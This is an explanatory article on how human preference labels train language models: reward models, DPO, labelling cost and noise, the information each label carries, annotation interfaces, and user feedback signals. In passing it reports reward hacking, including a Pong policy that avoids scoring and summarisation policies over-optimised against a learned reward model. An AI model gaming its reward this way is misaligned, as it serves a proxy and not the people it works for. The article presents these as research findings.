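# Collecting human preference data for language and image models, and learning a good policy from fewer labels

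## What is preference data, and how does it train a model?

Preference data is a record of people's judgements about a machine-learning model's outputs. Most often, a person compares two answers to the same question, or two images made from the same description, and marks the better one. Each recorded judgement is called a preference label. Developers of language and image models collect thousands of these labels and use them to tune a model they have already trained, so that it produces more outputs like the ones people chose. The model being tuned is called the policy. Given a prompt (the user's question or instruction), it assigns a probability to every possible response.

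This tuning comes after pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Pretraining gives the model a lot of knowledge but not the habit of answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model produces the right name, then moves on to senators and executive orders, and then to unrelated web text.

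Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful, and Lambert sorts it into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about its outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the outputs, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann and Weng, 2023) defines RLHF as reinforcement learning that learns from human feedback instead of relying on a reward function written by an engineer.

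### Why people compare outputs instead of writing a reward function

The reward function for a board game is easy to write, because it can give one point for a win. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The programmer would have to compute the reward from sensor readings, and a simple formula would often reward behaviour that doesn't satisfy the person. Raising the measured reward in ways that miss its purpose is called reward hacking.

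Language has the same difficulty. Researchers on text summarisation had a formula, ROUGE, which measures the overlap between a summary and a reference that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with labellers' choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE matched the labellers' choices about 57% of the time when the summaries came from an ordinary supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, the same as chance, when they came from the paper's preference-tuned model, which wrote better summaries.

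Developers could also collect demonstrations and train the model to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues point out that imitation penalises an invented fact and a harmless synonym in the same way, because both depart from the human text. There are also behaviours people can't demonstrate, such as how a robot with a very unhuman body should walk. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that, intuitively, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

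People could also be asked to score each answer out of ten. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also tested both formats with a program in place of the human. On simulated robot tasks, learning from the program's comparisons worked much better than learning from its exact scores, probably because the scores varied so much in scale. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better. A comparison does lose some information, because it shows only which answer is better, and both may be wrong.

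### One prompt, followed through

In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert asked two commercial chatbots to write a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. Response A is a neatly rhymed poem about a fish with an ocean in her heart. Response B rhymes more loosely and plays on the goldfish's three-second memory. Neither is correct or incorrect, and developers use preferences for cases like this. If a labeller picks A, the label consists of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

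In the standard pipeline this label does not touch the policy yet. It goes into training a reward model, which scores outputs in place of a person. Developers usually build one from a copy of the language model, replacing the last layer, which predicts tokens, with a layer that outputs a single number. Write r(A) for the number it gives response A. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects these numbers to choices:

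P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.0, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or a 73% chance that a person chooses A. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the difference matters, rewards of 101 and 100 also give 73%. Rewards therefore have no natural zero, and developers set one by convention.

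Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become probable. The loss for one label, the quantity that training pushes down, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.0, and the labeller chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, about 1.31. Training widens the gap between the chosen and rejected responses in proportion to the probability the reward model had assigned to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the labeller chose A and 0.73 if they chose B. A label the reward model already predicted with near certainty therefore changes it very little. Because the same parameters score every response, a label on one goldfish poem also changes the scores of other poems, so a reward model trained on a limited set of labels can score outputs no person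 has read.

The Bradley–Terry model makes strong assumptions. It places every response on one scale, so a single number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste. It also assumes that people choose the lower-reward response only by chance, and less often as the gap in reward grows. Real people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. At a gap of 5, this correction raises the predicted probability of choosing the worse response from 0.7% to nearly 6%, so one careless click distorts the reward model less.

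Next, the policy receives a prompt and generates a new response, which no person looks at. The reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The early language work used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The reward model is used because reinforcement learning needs far more trials than people can grade. Christiano and colleagues estimated that it cut the human share of the work by roughly three orders of magnitude.

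### The objective, and the penalty for drifting

Left to maximise the reward model's score alone, a policy will find outputs that score well for bad reasons. RLHF therefore maximises a difference:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response that the policy π generates for it. The reference policy π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. It is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy, where the ratio is how many times likelier a response is under the policy than under the reference. KL is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

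Suppose the policy writes a new goldfish poem that earns a reward of 1.0, and the policy is twenty times more likely to produce it than the starting model was. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3, leaving a net reward of 0.7. If β is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, which exceeds the reward, so training would favour a plainer poem more typical of the starting model.

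Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are reliable. It also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise reward tends to collapse onto one high-scoring answer. They trained policies under penalties of different strengths and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. The penalty limits how far training can exploit the reward model's errors but doesn't correct them.

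### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same labels without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known solution to the objective above. For any reward r, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In words: take the starting model's probability for each response, multiply it up or down according to the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also be solved for the reward:

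r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss in terms of the policy itself:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

This is the reward-model loss with the reward replaced by β times the log of how much more likely the policy has made a response. Training raises the probability of the chosen poem and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly where the policy currently ranks the two in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

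With β at 0.1, a 73% preference for A requires the two logarithms to differ by 10, a factor of about 22,000 in relative probability. If each poem is a hundred tokens long, making each token of A about 5% more likely and each token of B about 5% less likely produces that difference.

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with simpler machinery and much less computation. It still needs people to produce the labels. In its original form, it trains on a fixed set of labels and generates no new outputs during training, so the outputs the policy learns to produce along the way are never scored.

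### Whose outputs, and when

On-policy data consists of labels on outputs from the model being trained, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means that the outputs come from the policy's most recent version. Lambert notes that people who collect preference labels use it more loosely, for outputs from a recent version or the same family of models. The source matters because models phrase things differently, and a choice between two responses the policy would never generate is a poor guide to the responses it does generate.

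In offline learning, developers collect all the labels before they update the policy, while in online learning they update it as labels arrive. If developers collect one large batch of labels on the starting model's outputs, the learning is offline. The data are on-policy when training begins but become less so as the policy changes. Many projects fall between the two. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, and called this offline, although later batches could include outputs from updated policies.

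In the online version that Christiano and colleagues ran, the policy acted, people compared clips of its behaviour, and the reward model was refitted, all at the same time. They also tried collecting every label at the start, with a program instead of people supplying the choices, but the results were poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The early labels had captured only part of the true reward and did not cover the situations the policy later reached.

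### From Atari to chatbots

Learning from preferences is older than language models; Kaufmann and Weng trace RLHF to earlier work on preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks in 2017. Their method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robot tasks with 700 human comparisons per task, and had mixed results on Atari with 5,500 per game. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

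Stiennon and colleagues turned to summarisation in 2020, collecting 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the summaries of their tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The tuned models had learned to write longer summaries, which explained part of their advantage, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

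Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer of OpenAI might type. They called the result InstructGPT, and its three steps became the standard recipe:

1. Labellers wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, on about 13,000 prompts.
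2. Labellers ranked outputs for some 33,000 further prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Customers had supplied 26,584 of these prompts and labellers had written 6,623.
3. The researchers tuned the policy against the reward model with PPO on 31,000 customer prompts, for which they needed no labels at all.

About 40 contractors did the labelling. They ranked four to nine responses to each comparison prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in training. Labellers preferred the outputs of the tuned policy, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

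In 2026, post-training uses human preference labels alongside AI feedback (labels or scores that a model produces) and automatically checked rewards. Lambert describes the proportions as unknown for the latest models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data used during reinforcement learning. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, recorded in mid-2026, Lambert guessed that some human labels are still used while synthetic data plays a much bigger part. Timbers observed that DPO had largely disappeared from the leading recipes.

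### A good policy and a general one

A good policy earns high reward under people's true preferences. The reward model's score only estimates those preferences, and the policy was trained to raise that score, so a high score isn't enough to show that the policy is good. Researchers therefore test a policy by showing people new outputs from it and counting how often people prefer these to outputs from a baseline.

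A general policy does well on prompts, tasks and users not represented in its preference labels. Early results were encouraging. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation models, whose preference data covered only Reddit posts, summarised news articles nearly as well as a model trained on news. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, though its data were more than 96% English and contained little code.

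The evidence is weaker for users. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labellers who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original group did. Reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose data they had. But the second group came from the same vendors as the first, and both groups were guessing at the intentions of customers they had never met. Ouyang and colleagues described the result as alignment to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

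Label efficiency, also called sample efficiency, is how few human labels a method needs to reach a given quality of policy. A claim of efficiency has to specify the quality it refers to, because a method may need few labels to do well on the prompts people judged but many more to do well on others. Collecting more labels of the same kind brings diminishing returns. In the summarisation work, each doubling of the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%. At that rate, going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about as much accuracy as going from 8,000 to 16,000, but takes four times as many new labels.

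## What does a human judgement cost, and how much does it tell the model?

If doubling the number of comparisons makes a reward model only about one percentage point more accurate, the price of each comparison matters a good deal. Most of that money pays for the labeller's time. Labelling ergonomics covers the time, attention, skill and interface actions that a judgement requires from the labeller.

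### A labelling session

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps a labeller takes to choose between two long answers to the same question. The labeller first has to understand the conversation so far, then reads both answers in full and looks for passages that deal with the same point, which usually means going back and forth between the two texts. Each difference gives the labeller a small preference for one answer, and the labeller has to combine these preferences into a single choice.

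If the answers contain factual claims, somebody has to check those too, and checking can take longer than reading. Without a rigorous check, a label mostly records how correct the answer looked. A rater who worked on Google's Gemini models told the Guardian that her limit for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words per response (reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, 2025). Google replied that such ratings measure how well its systems work and don't directly affect its models, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*. The ratings may therefore be evaluation data rather than training labels, but the work is much the same. In 2023, workers sometimes had three minutes per answer, under guidelines that did not require a rigorous fact check, according to Bloomberg's reporting cited in Popular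 Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'*.

Measured times per judgement range from about ten seconds to seven minutes. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people rating image captions took around ten seconds each time. In *EstLLM* (2026), 74 students each compared 24 pairs of two-turn conversations in Estonian, filling in several criteria for each pair. The median student took 2 hours and 24 minutes, or six minutes per pair. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 419 seconds for plain A-or-B choices between long answers about a source document, after removing outliers to exclude breaks.

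Few machine-learning researchers want to annotate data themselves. At a 2023 conference, a crowdsourcing specialist who gave a tutorial with Lambert asked a room of hundreds who wanted to do RLHF, and every hand went up. When the specialist asked who wanted to annotate the data, five or ten hands stayed up.

### What the time costs

At $15 an hour, a seven-minute comparison costs about $1.75 in wages, and a ten-second one about four cents. Fifteen dollars was the median hourly wage in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 data workers in the United States run by a union, AWU-CWA, and an advocacy group, TechEquity. The respondents may not be typical, but their answers suggest that these figures leave out time spent waiting for tasks. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available.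 Of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately.

Advertised rates are much higher. On 5 December 2026, the job board *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs) showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. At that rate, the seven-minute comparison costs about $5.80. The listings include jobs for specialists in coding, mathematics and other fields, and the advertised rates don't show how many paid hours a worker gets.

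In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues cite studies in which higher wages increased the amount of labelling but not its quality. They also object to the usual practice of comparing label-efficient methods by the number of labels each one needs. A method that halves this number by asking harder questions may save no human time, so they recommend recording labelling time as well.

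### Formats, and the most that each can carry

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A judgement with n possible answers carries at most log₂(n) bits. A choice between two outputs therefore carries at most 1 bit, and a ranking of K outputs carries at most log₂(K!) bits, because K outputs can be ordered in K! = K × (K − 1) × … × 1 ways.

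| Format | Outputs to read | What it records | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2 | Which is better | 1 bit |
| 5-point comparison | 2 | Which is better and how strongly, or a tie | 2.3 bits |
| 8-point comparison | 2 | Which is better and how strongly, with no ties | 3 bits |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 1 | Where one output stands on the labeller's own scale | 2.8 bits |
| Ranking of 4 outputs | 4 | The full order | 4.6 bits |
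| Ranking of 9 outputs | 9 | The full order | 18.5 bits |

Ratings carry less information than the upper limits for their scales, because people don't use every point equally often or mean quite the same thing by a 5 each time. The tutorial speaker's main objection to absolute ratings was that annotators have their own scales, which makes the scores hard to combine. In the image-caption experiment, comparisons were not significantly faster than direct ratings, because participants had to read two captions instead of one, but participants found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. OpenAI's InstructGPT labellers did both, according to Shi and colleagues. They rated each output from 1 to 7 and recorded various other details about it on one page, then ranked all the outputs on another.

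The comparison scales record the strength of a preference, but developers often discard it. Lambert notes that early projects with an 8-point scale reduced each answer to a binary choice before training the reward model. The labeller still has to decide between "slightly" and "much", but the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the winner.

In the table, ranking gives more information per output read than a pairwise choice does, about two bits in a ranking of nine compared with half a bit. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs but only 18.5 bits, because many of the pairs follow from others (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). This is one reason Ouyang and colleagues had to keep the pairs from one prompt together in training. Ranking reduces only the reading. A person who sorts nine answers by comparing them two at a time needs at least 19 decisions in the worst case, and has to remember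 what all nine said.

### What a noisy label carries

Real labels fall well short of these limits. To see how far, suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that two labellers are trying to report it. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate a is

a = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

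p = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If the two agree 73% of the time, p is 0.84. Each labeller reports the right answer 84% of the time, and they agree less often than that because either of them may slip. The uncertainty that remains after one such label is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0.64 bits for p = 0.84. There was 1 bit to settle, so the label carries about 0.36 bits.

An agreement rate near 73% is ordinary. Labellers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project agreed 72% of the time, according to Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*. CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47 for their seven-minute comparisons. Kappa is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If two options are chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.47 means people agree 73% or 74%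 of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with higher agreement on law than on the arts. The lowest rate was 56%, in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), where people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

| Task | Agreement | Chance that one label is right | Information per label |
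|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasiveness of arguments | 56% | 67% | 0.09 bits |
| Research reports | 71% | 83% | 0.34 bits |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 72% | 83% | 0.35 bits |
| Worked example | 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits |

Information falls much faster than agreement. A label on persuasiveness carries about a quarter as much as a label in the worked example.

By the same arithmetic, a model that always knew the right answer would match a single expert 83% of the time, since they would differ only when the expert was wrong. This casts doubt on the common reading, used in the research-report project, that the experts' 71.4% agreement is a practical ceiling for any model trained on their labels. The project's own model reached 65.7%, so it has more room to improve than that ceiling suggests.

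It also helps to explain why developers often collect one label per pair. Gooding and colleagues recount that Stiennon and colleagues could raise agreement from 72% to 77% by taking the most common answer of three labellers, but preferred to label more summaries. Under the assumptions of the worked example, three labels carry 0.71 bits in total if they are all on one pair, and 1.09 bits if they are on three different pairs. Repeated labels are the better use of money when a developer needs to be sure of particular answers, as in a test set.

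### Where the calculation goes wrong

The figure of 0.36 bits depends on four assumptions that are all false to some degree: that each comparison has a right answer, that both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, that mistakes are independent, and that every comparison is equally hard.

How much a label tells the model varies most visibly with difficulty. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sorted texts by how much language models disagreed about them. Human experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed, and 60% of the time where the models disagreed. If these had been two-way choices, a label on an easy text would carry 0.77 bits and a label on a hard one 0.15. But an easy label may be less useful if the reward model can already predict the answer. If the model already gives A a 90% chance of being better, a label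 from a person who is right 84% of the time carries only 0.14 bits.

Labellers' mistakes are not independent either. Lambert lists several biases that labellers share, including preferences for long answers, for certain formatting and for whatever comes first in a response. Two people who both prefer the longer answer will agree, and the calculation treats their shared bias as information about quality. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that working conditions could also cause shared errors. If many raters' states change in the same direction during a session, their labels could be distorted together, and averaging over more people would not remove the error. The paper proposes a way to audit for this, but the size of the effect is still unknown.

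The assumption of a right answer is the hardest to defend. Two people may disagree about a goldfish poem because they like different poems, and neither has made a mistake. Asking the same person twice is one way to separate taste from noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose between two chatbot responses to each of their own questions. One response drew on personal information about them. Ten of these people judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and picked the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). So people disagree with themselves nearly as often as with others, and much of the noise in preference data can't be explained by differences in taste.

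That experiment also gives a reason to record how strong each preference is. When people had first said that a response was "much" better, they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had said "slightly". By the formula above, a "much" carries about three times as much information as a "slightly". The formula fits only roughly here, because people could also answer "about the same", and with only 75 comparisons the gap could be due to chance. Even so, it led the researchers to test their models only on the clear preferences.

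### Why people give noisy answers

Kaufmann and colleagues list causes of unreliable answers that survey researchers have studied for decades. Some people satisfice, which means they settle for a quick answer that will do, and in the extreme case they click the same option every time. People tend to favour the first or last item they see, and an item looks better or worse depending on what came just before it. They also get tired and misunderstand the task, and misunderstandings are easier to correct in person than over the internet. The time between answers varies from seconds to minutes, which matters when a policy learns while labels arrive. One of Christiano and colleagues' training runs suffered because a labeller departed from the usual schedule.

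Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had measured annotator fatigue in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The closest recent measurement comes from sentiment labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled successive batches, and the average run of identical labels from one annotator grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the sixth and seventh. For two of the three, runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement fell most steeply. They seem to have been labelling without much thought, although three people is a small sample and preference comparisons may tire people differently.

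Labellers and the researchers who hired them can also misunderstand each other. Kaufmann and colleagues cite Ziegler and colleagues, whose contractors matched the researchers' own choices 38% of the time on a sentiment task and 46% of the time on summarisation. Each choice was among four outputs, so random choices would match 25% of the time. The contractors were not the only source of disagreement, since the researchers matched one another only 60% of the time on a small subset.

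The usual defence against poor labelling is to mix in tasks with known answers and drop the labellers who fail them. Few preference tasks have known answers, so the tutorial speaker suggested pairing a normal output with one from a clearly weaker model, so that almost anybody who reads both will choose the same one. This catches labellers who aren't reading, but does little about careful labellers who have understood the instructions differently.

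### Better interfaces, and the time they take

Experiments so far suggest that a better interface can help people with hard comparisons between two outputs, though the comparisons usually take longer.

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) built a labelling tool for videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. It marks key moments in each video, points out unusual features such as an odd path or speed, and suggests a break when a person's answers become inconsistent. Of 42 people, one group used the tool and the other saw two plain videos side by side. Everybody labelled 105 different pairs, plus ten repeats to check consistency. People using the tool gave the same answer on 89% of the repeats, compared with 79% for people using the plain interface. The group with the tool took about 16 seconds per pair (1,877 seconds in total), compared with 12 (1,350 in total) for the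 other group.

Putting the two consistency rates into the formula above gives 0.47 bits per label for the plain interface and 0.68 for the tool. That is 44% more information for 39% more time, so the two are about even per minute of labour. The estimate is rough, and it treats consistency as if it were accuracy. A person who always prefers the faster arm will be perfectly consistent and may still miss what matters. People also found the work less boring with the tool. The two groups were about equally confident in their labels, so confidence was a poor guide to consistency.

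For text, Shi and colleagues built DxHF, an interface that uses a language model to split long answers into short statements, each containing one piece of information. It fades the statements that seem less relevant to the question and links similar statements in the two answers. In an online experiment, 160 people each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with ordinary text. Their choices matched those recorded in a public Anthropic dataset 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% without it, but they took 18 seconds longer on average with DxHF. The gain in agreement was larger, at 6.4 percentage points, among people who weren't fully certain of all their answers.

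When labels are only slightly more accurate than chance, a small gain in accuracy can double the information they carry. If the dataset's choices are right, a label that matches them 61.6% of the time carries 0.04 bits, and one that matches 66.3% of the time carries 0.08. Doubling the information justifies an extra 18 seconds per comparison if an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds, as it surely does for two answers of five sentences or more. However, the dataset's own labels are noisy, and the experiment used only ten comparisons, all chosen to need no specialist knowledge. Some participants found the extra information they were given distracting on simple questions. Shi and colleagues say the method doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence, which a list of separate claims can't convey.

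A new interface can also slow annotators down and reduce their agreement. Gooding and colleagues gave six trained annotators a redesigned page for comparing summaries, with clearer text and a tool for highlighting words. The annotators had helped to design the page, and all of them called the highlighting useful, though one never used it. They worked more slowly on the new page, and the average kappa between them fell from 0.59 to 0.46. This isn't a fair test of the design, because the task also changed. On the old page, annotators picked the best of five summaries, while on the new one they ranked as many good summaries as they wanted to choose. They also had six months' practice on the old page. Over the last 100 annotations, kappa recovered to 0.52, which suggests that some of the drop was due to unfamiliarity.

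A better interface can make annotation faster. Ten bilingual annotators in *Pearmut* (2026) alternated between two tools for assessing translations, and averaged 124 seconds per item with the new tool against 145 with the old. They credited a more responsive page and a layout that let them read the two languages side by side. Another way to get more information per minute is to ask annotators for more while they still have both answers in mind. In CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, having annotators also mark the good and bad passages raised the time per pair only from 419 to 455 seconds.

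### Buying labels from a vendor

Most of these experiments involved a few dozen people and simple payment. A developer that wants tens of thousands of preference labels either hires its own annotators or contracts with a data vendor. Lambert writes from experience about using a vendor, and much of the cost he describes is unrelated to the time spent on each comparison.

The buyer first has to find a vendor with available annotators. Vendors favour large or famous customers, and often discount the first batches to win future business. The buyer and vendor then agree on detailed written instructions that cover priorities and difficult cases. Work in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, has to be booked weeks ahead, so a team can't always postpone it.

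In Lambert's timeline for a small contract, of around $500,000, the labels arrive in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. The buyer uses the first weeks for calibration, inspecting the data, finding out how labellers have read the instructions, and correcting any misreadings. Buyers expect to discard more of these early batches for poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model.

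He doesn't give a price per label, but the wages above allow a rough calculation. If the entire $500,000 went to people earning $15 an hour who spent seven minutes on each comparison, it would buy about 286,000 labels. At 0.36 bits each, they would hold roughly 100,000 bits of information, or 13 kilobytes, about the size of four or five pages of plain text. At $50 an hour, the total falls to about 4 kilobytes. A real contract also has to cover the vendor's managers, quality checks and profit. If the buyer throws away two of six equal batches, each label it keeps costs 50% more.

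Labels can also lose value after delivery, because they become less on-policy as the model changes. If a team's training code isn't ready when the batches arrive, the labels may compare answers the model no longer writes by the time the team can use them. Collection continues under the contract anyway. Lambert describes teams in the last weeks of a contract still collecting preferences on outputs from models they have lost confidence in, and he thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of such data never goes into a final model.

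## How do chat and coding products learn from their users?

A company with a popular chatbot or code editor can collect judgements from its users without hiring anyone to make them. Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback, which is more common, is a signal the developer infers from behaviour, such as accepting a suggested line of code or leaving an edit in place.

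Users know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to guess. However, users have read no labelling instructions, and nobody pays them to read an answer properly or check its facts. Developers get far more signals from users than they could afford to buy, but each one is harder to interpret.

### The signals, and what they leave out

The table runs roughly from the rarest signal to the most common.

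| Signal | How often it occurs | How soon it arrives | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji reaction | On about 0.1% of messages in Meta's chatbot | Soon after reading | Whether the answer was correct |
| Thumbs up or down | Usually on a small fraction of answers | Soon after reading | The reason for the vote |
| Side-by-side choice | Only when the product shows two answers | After the person has looked at both | Whether either answer was good |
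| Dissatisfied follow-up | When a person complains in the next message | Usually within minutes | The views of people who give up and leave |
| Surviving edit | For every edit an agent makes | After a waiting period the developer chooses | Whether anybody checked the edit |
| Accepted suggestion | For every suggestion on screen | Within seconds | Whether the code works, or stays |

Most people ignore feedback buttons. Au (2026), in *Feedback mechanisms are terrible data sources*, draws on two decades of collecting feedback on all sorts of products, and writes that often only a fraction of one percent of requests get an answer. The people who do answer tend to be either upset or delighted, and their answers are hard to interpret. When researchers asked people what they had meant by a negative rating, some had disliked the look of a response, some were angry at a different product, and some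 had clicked by accident or read the scale backwards.

A rare signal can carry only a little information. A reaction that appears on 0.1% of messages carries at most 0.011 bits per message, by the formula for H(p) used earlier for noisy labels. That is about a thirtieth of the 0.36 bits in a typical paid comparison. If programmers accept 30% of code suggestions, each response to a suggestion can carry up to 0.88 bits. Responding takes no extra effort, because programmers have to accept or ignore the suggestion to keep working.

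### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on these hearts and used it to train a policy. They describe the hearts as implicit feedback, although users send them on purpose.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so a million messages chosen at random would contain about 1,000. The researchers therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had a heart. Collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages (100,000 / 0.001), or more than three months of output from a chatbot that sends a million messages a day, so the method suits only very large products.

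Each example contained a response, the prompt before it, up to ten turns of conversation, and a label of 1 if the user had added a heart and 0 if not. The reward model started as a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and learned to output P, the probability of a heart. Its loss is −log P when there was a heart and −log(1 − P) when there wasn't. The user saw only one answer to each prompt, so this loss doesn't compare two answers as the Bradley–Terry loss does. P can therefore depend on the user's situation as well as on the response, and the 900,000 examples labeled 0 include good answers that users didn't mark.

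To test how much the missing comparison matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of pairwise labels from Anthropic, threw away one response from each pair at random, and marked the other as good or bad. A reward model trained on these single responses was only 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on full pairs. But somebody had judged every response in that dataset, whereas a chatbot user who doesn't add a heart usually hasn't judged the response.

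The reward model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, and compared each version's average score on 10,000 prompts with the change in its rate of hearts in live A/B tests, which assign users at random to different versions. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even a correlation of 0.80 would make the score useful for predicting how often a new version will earn hearts. However, they found the reward model poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

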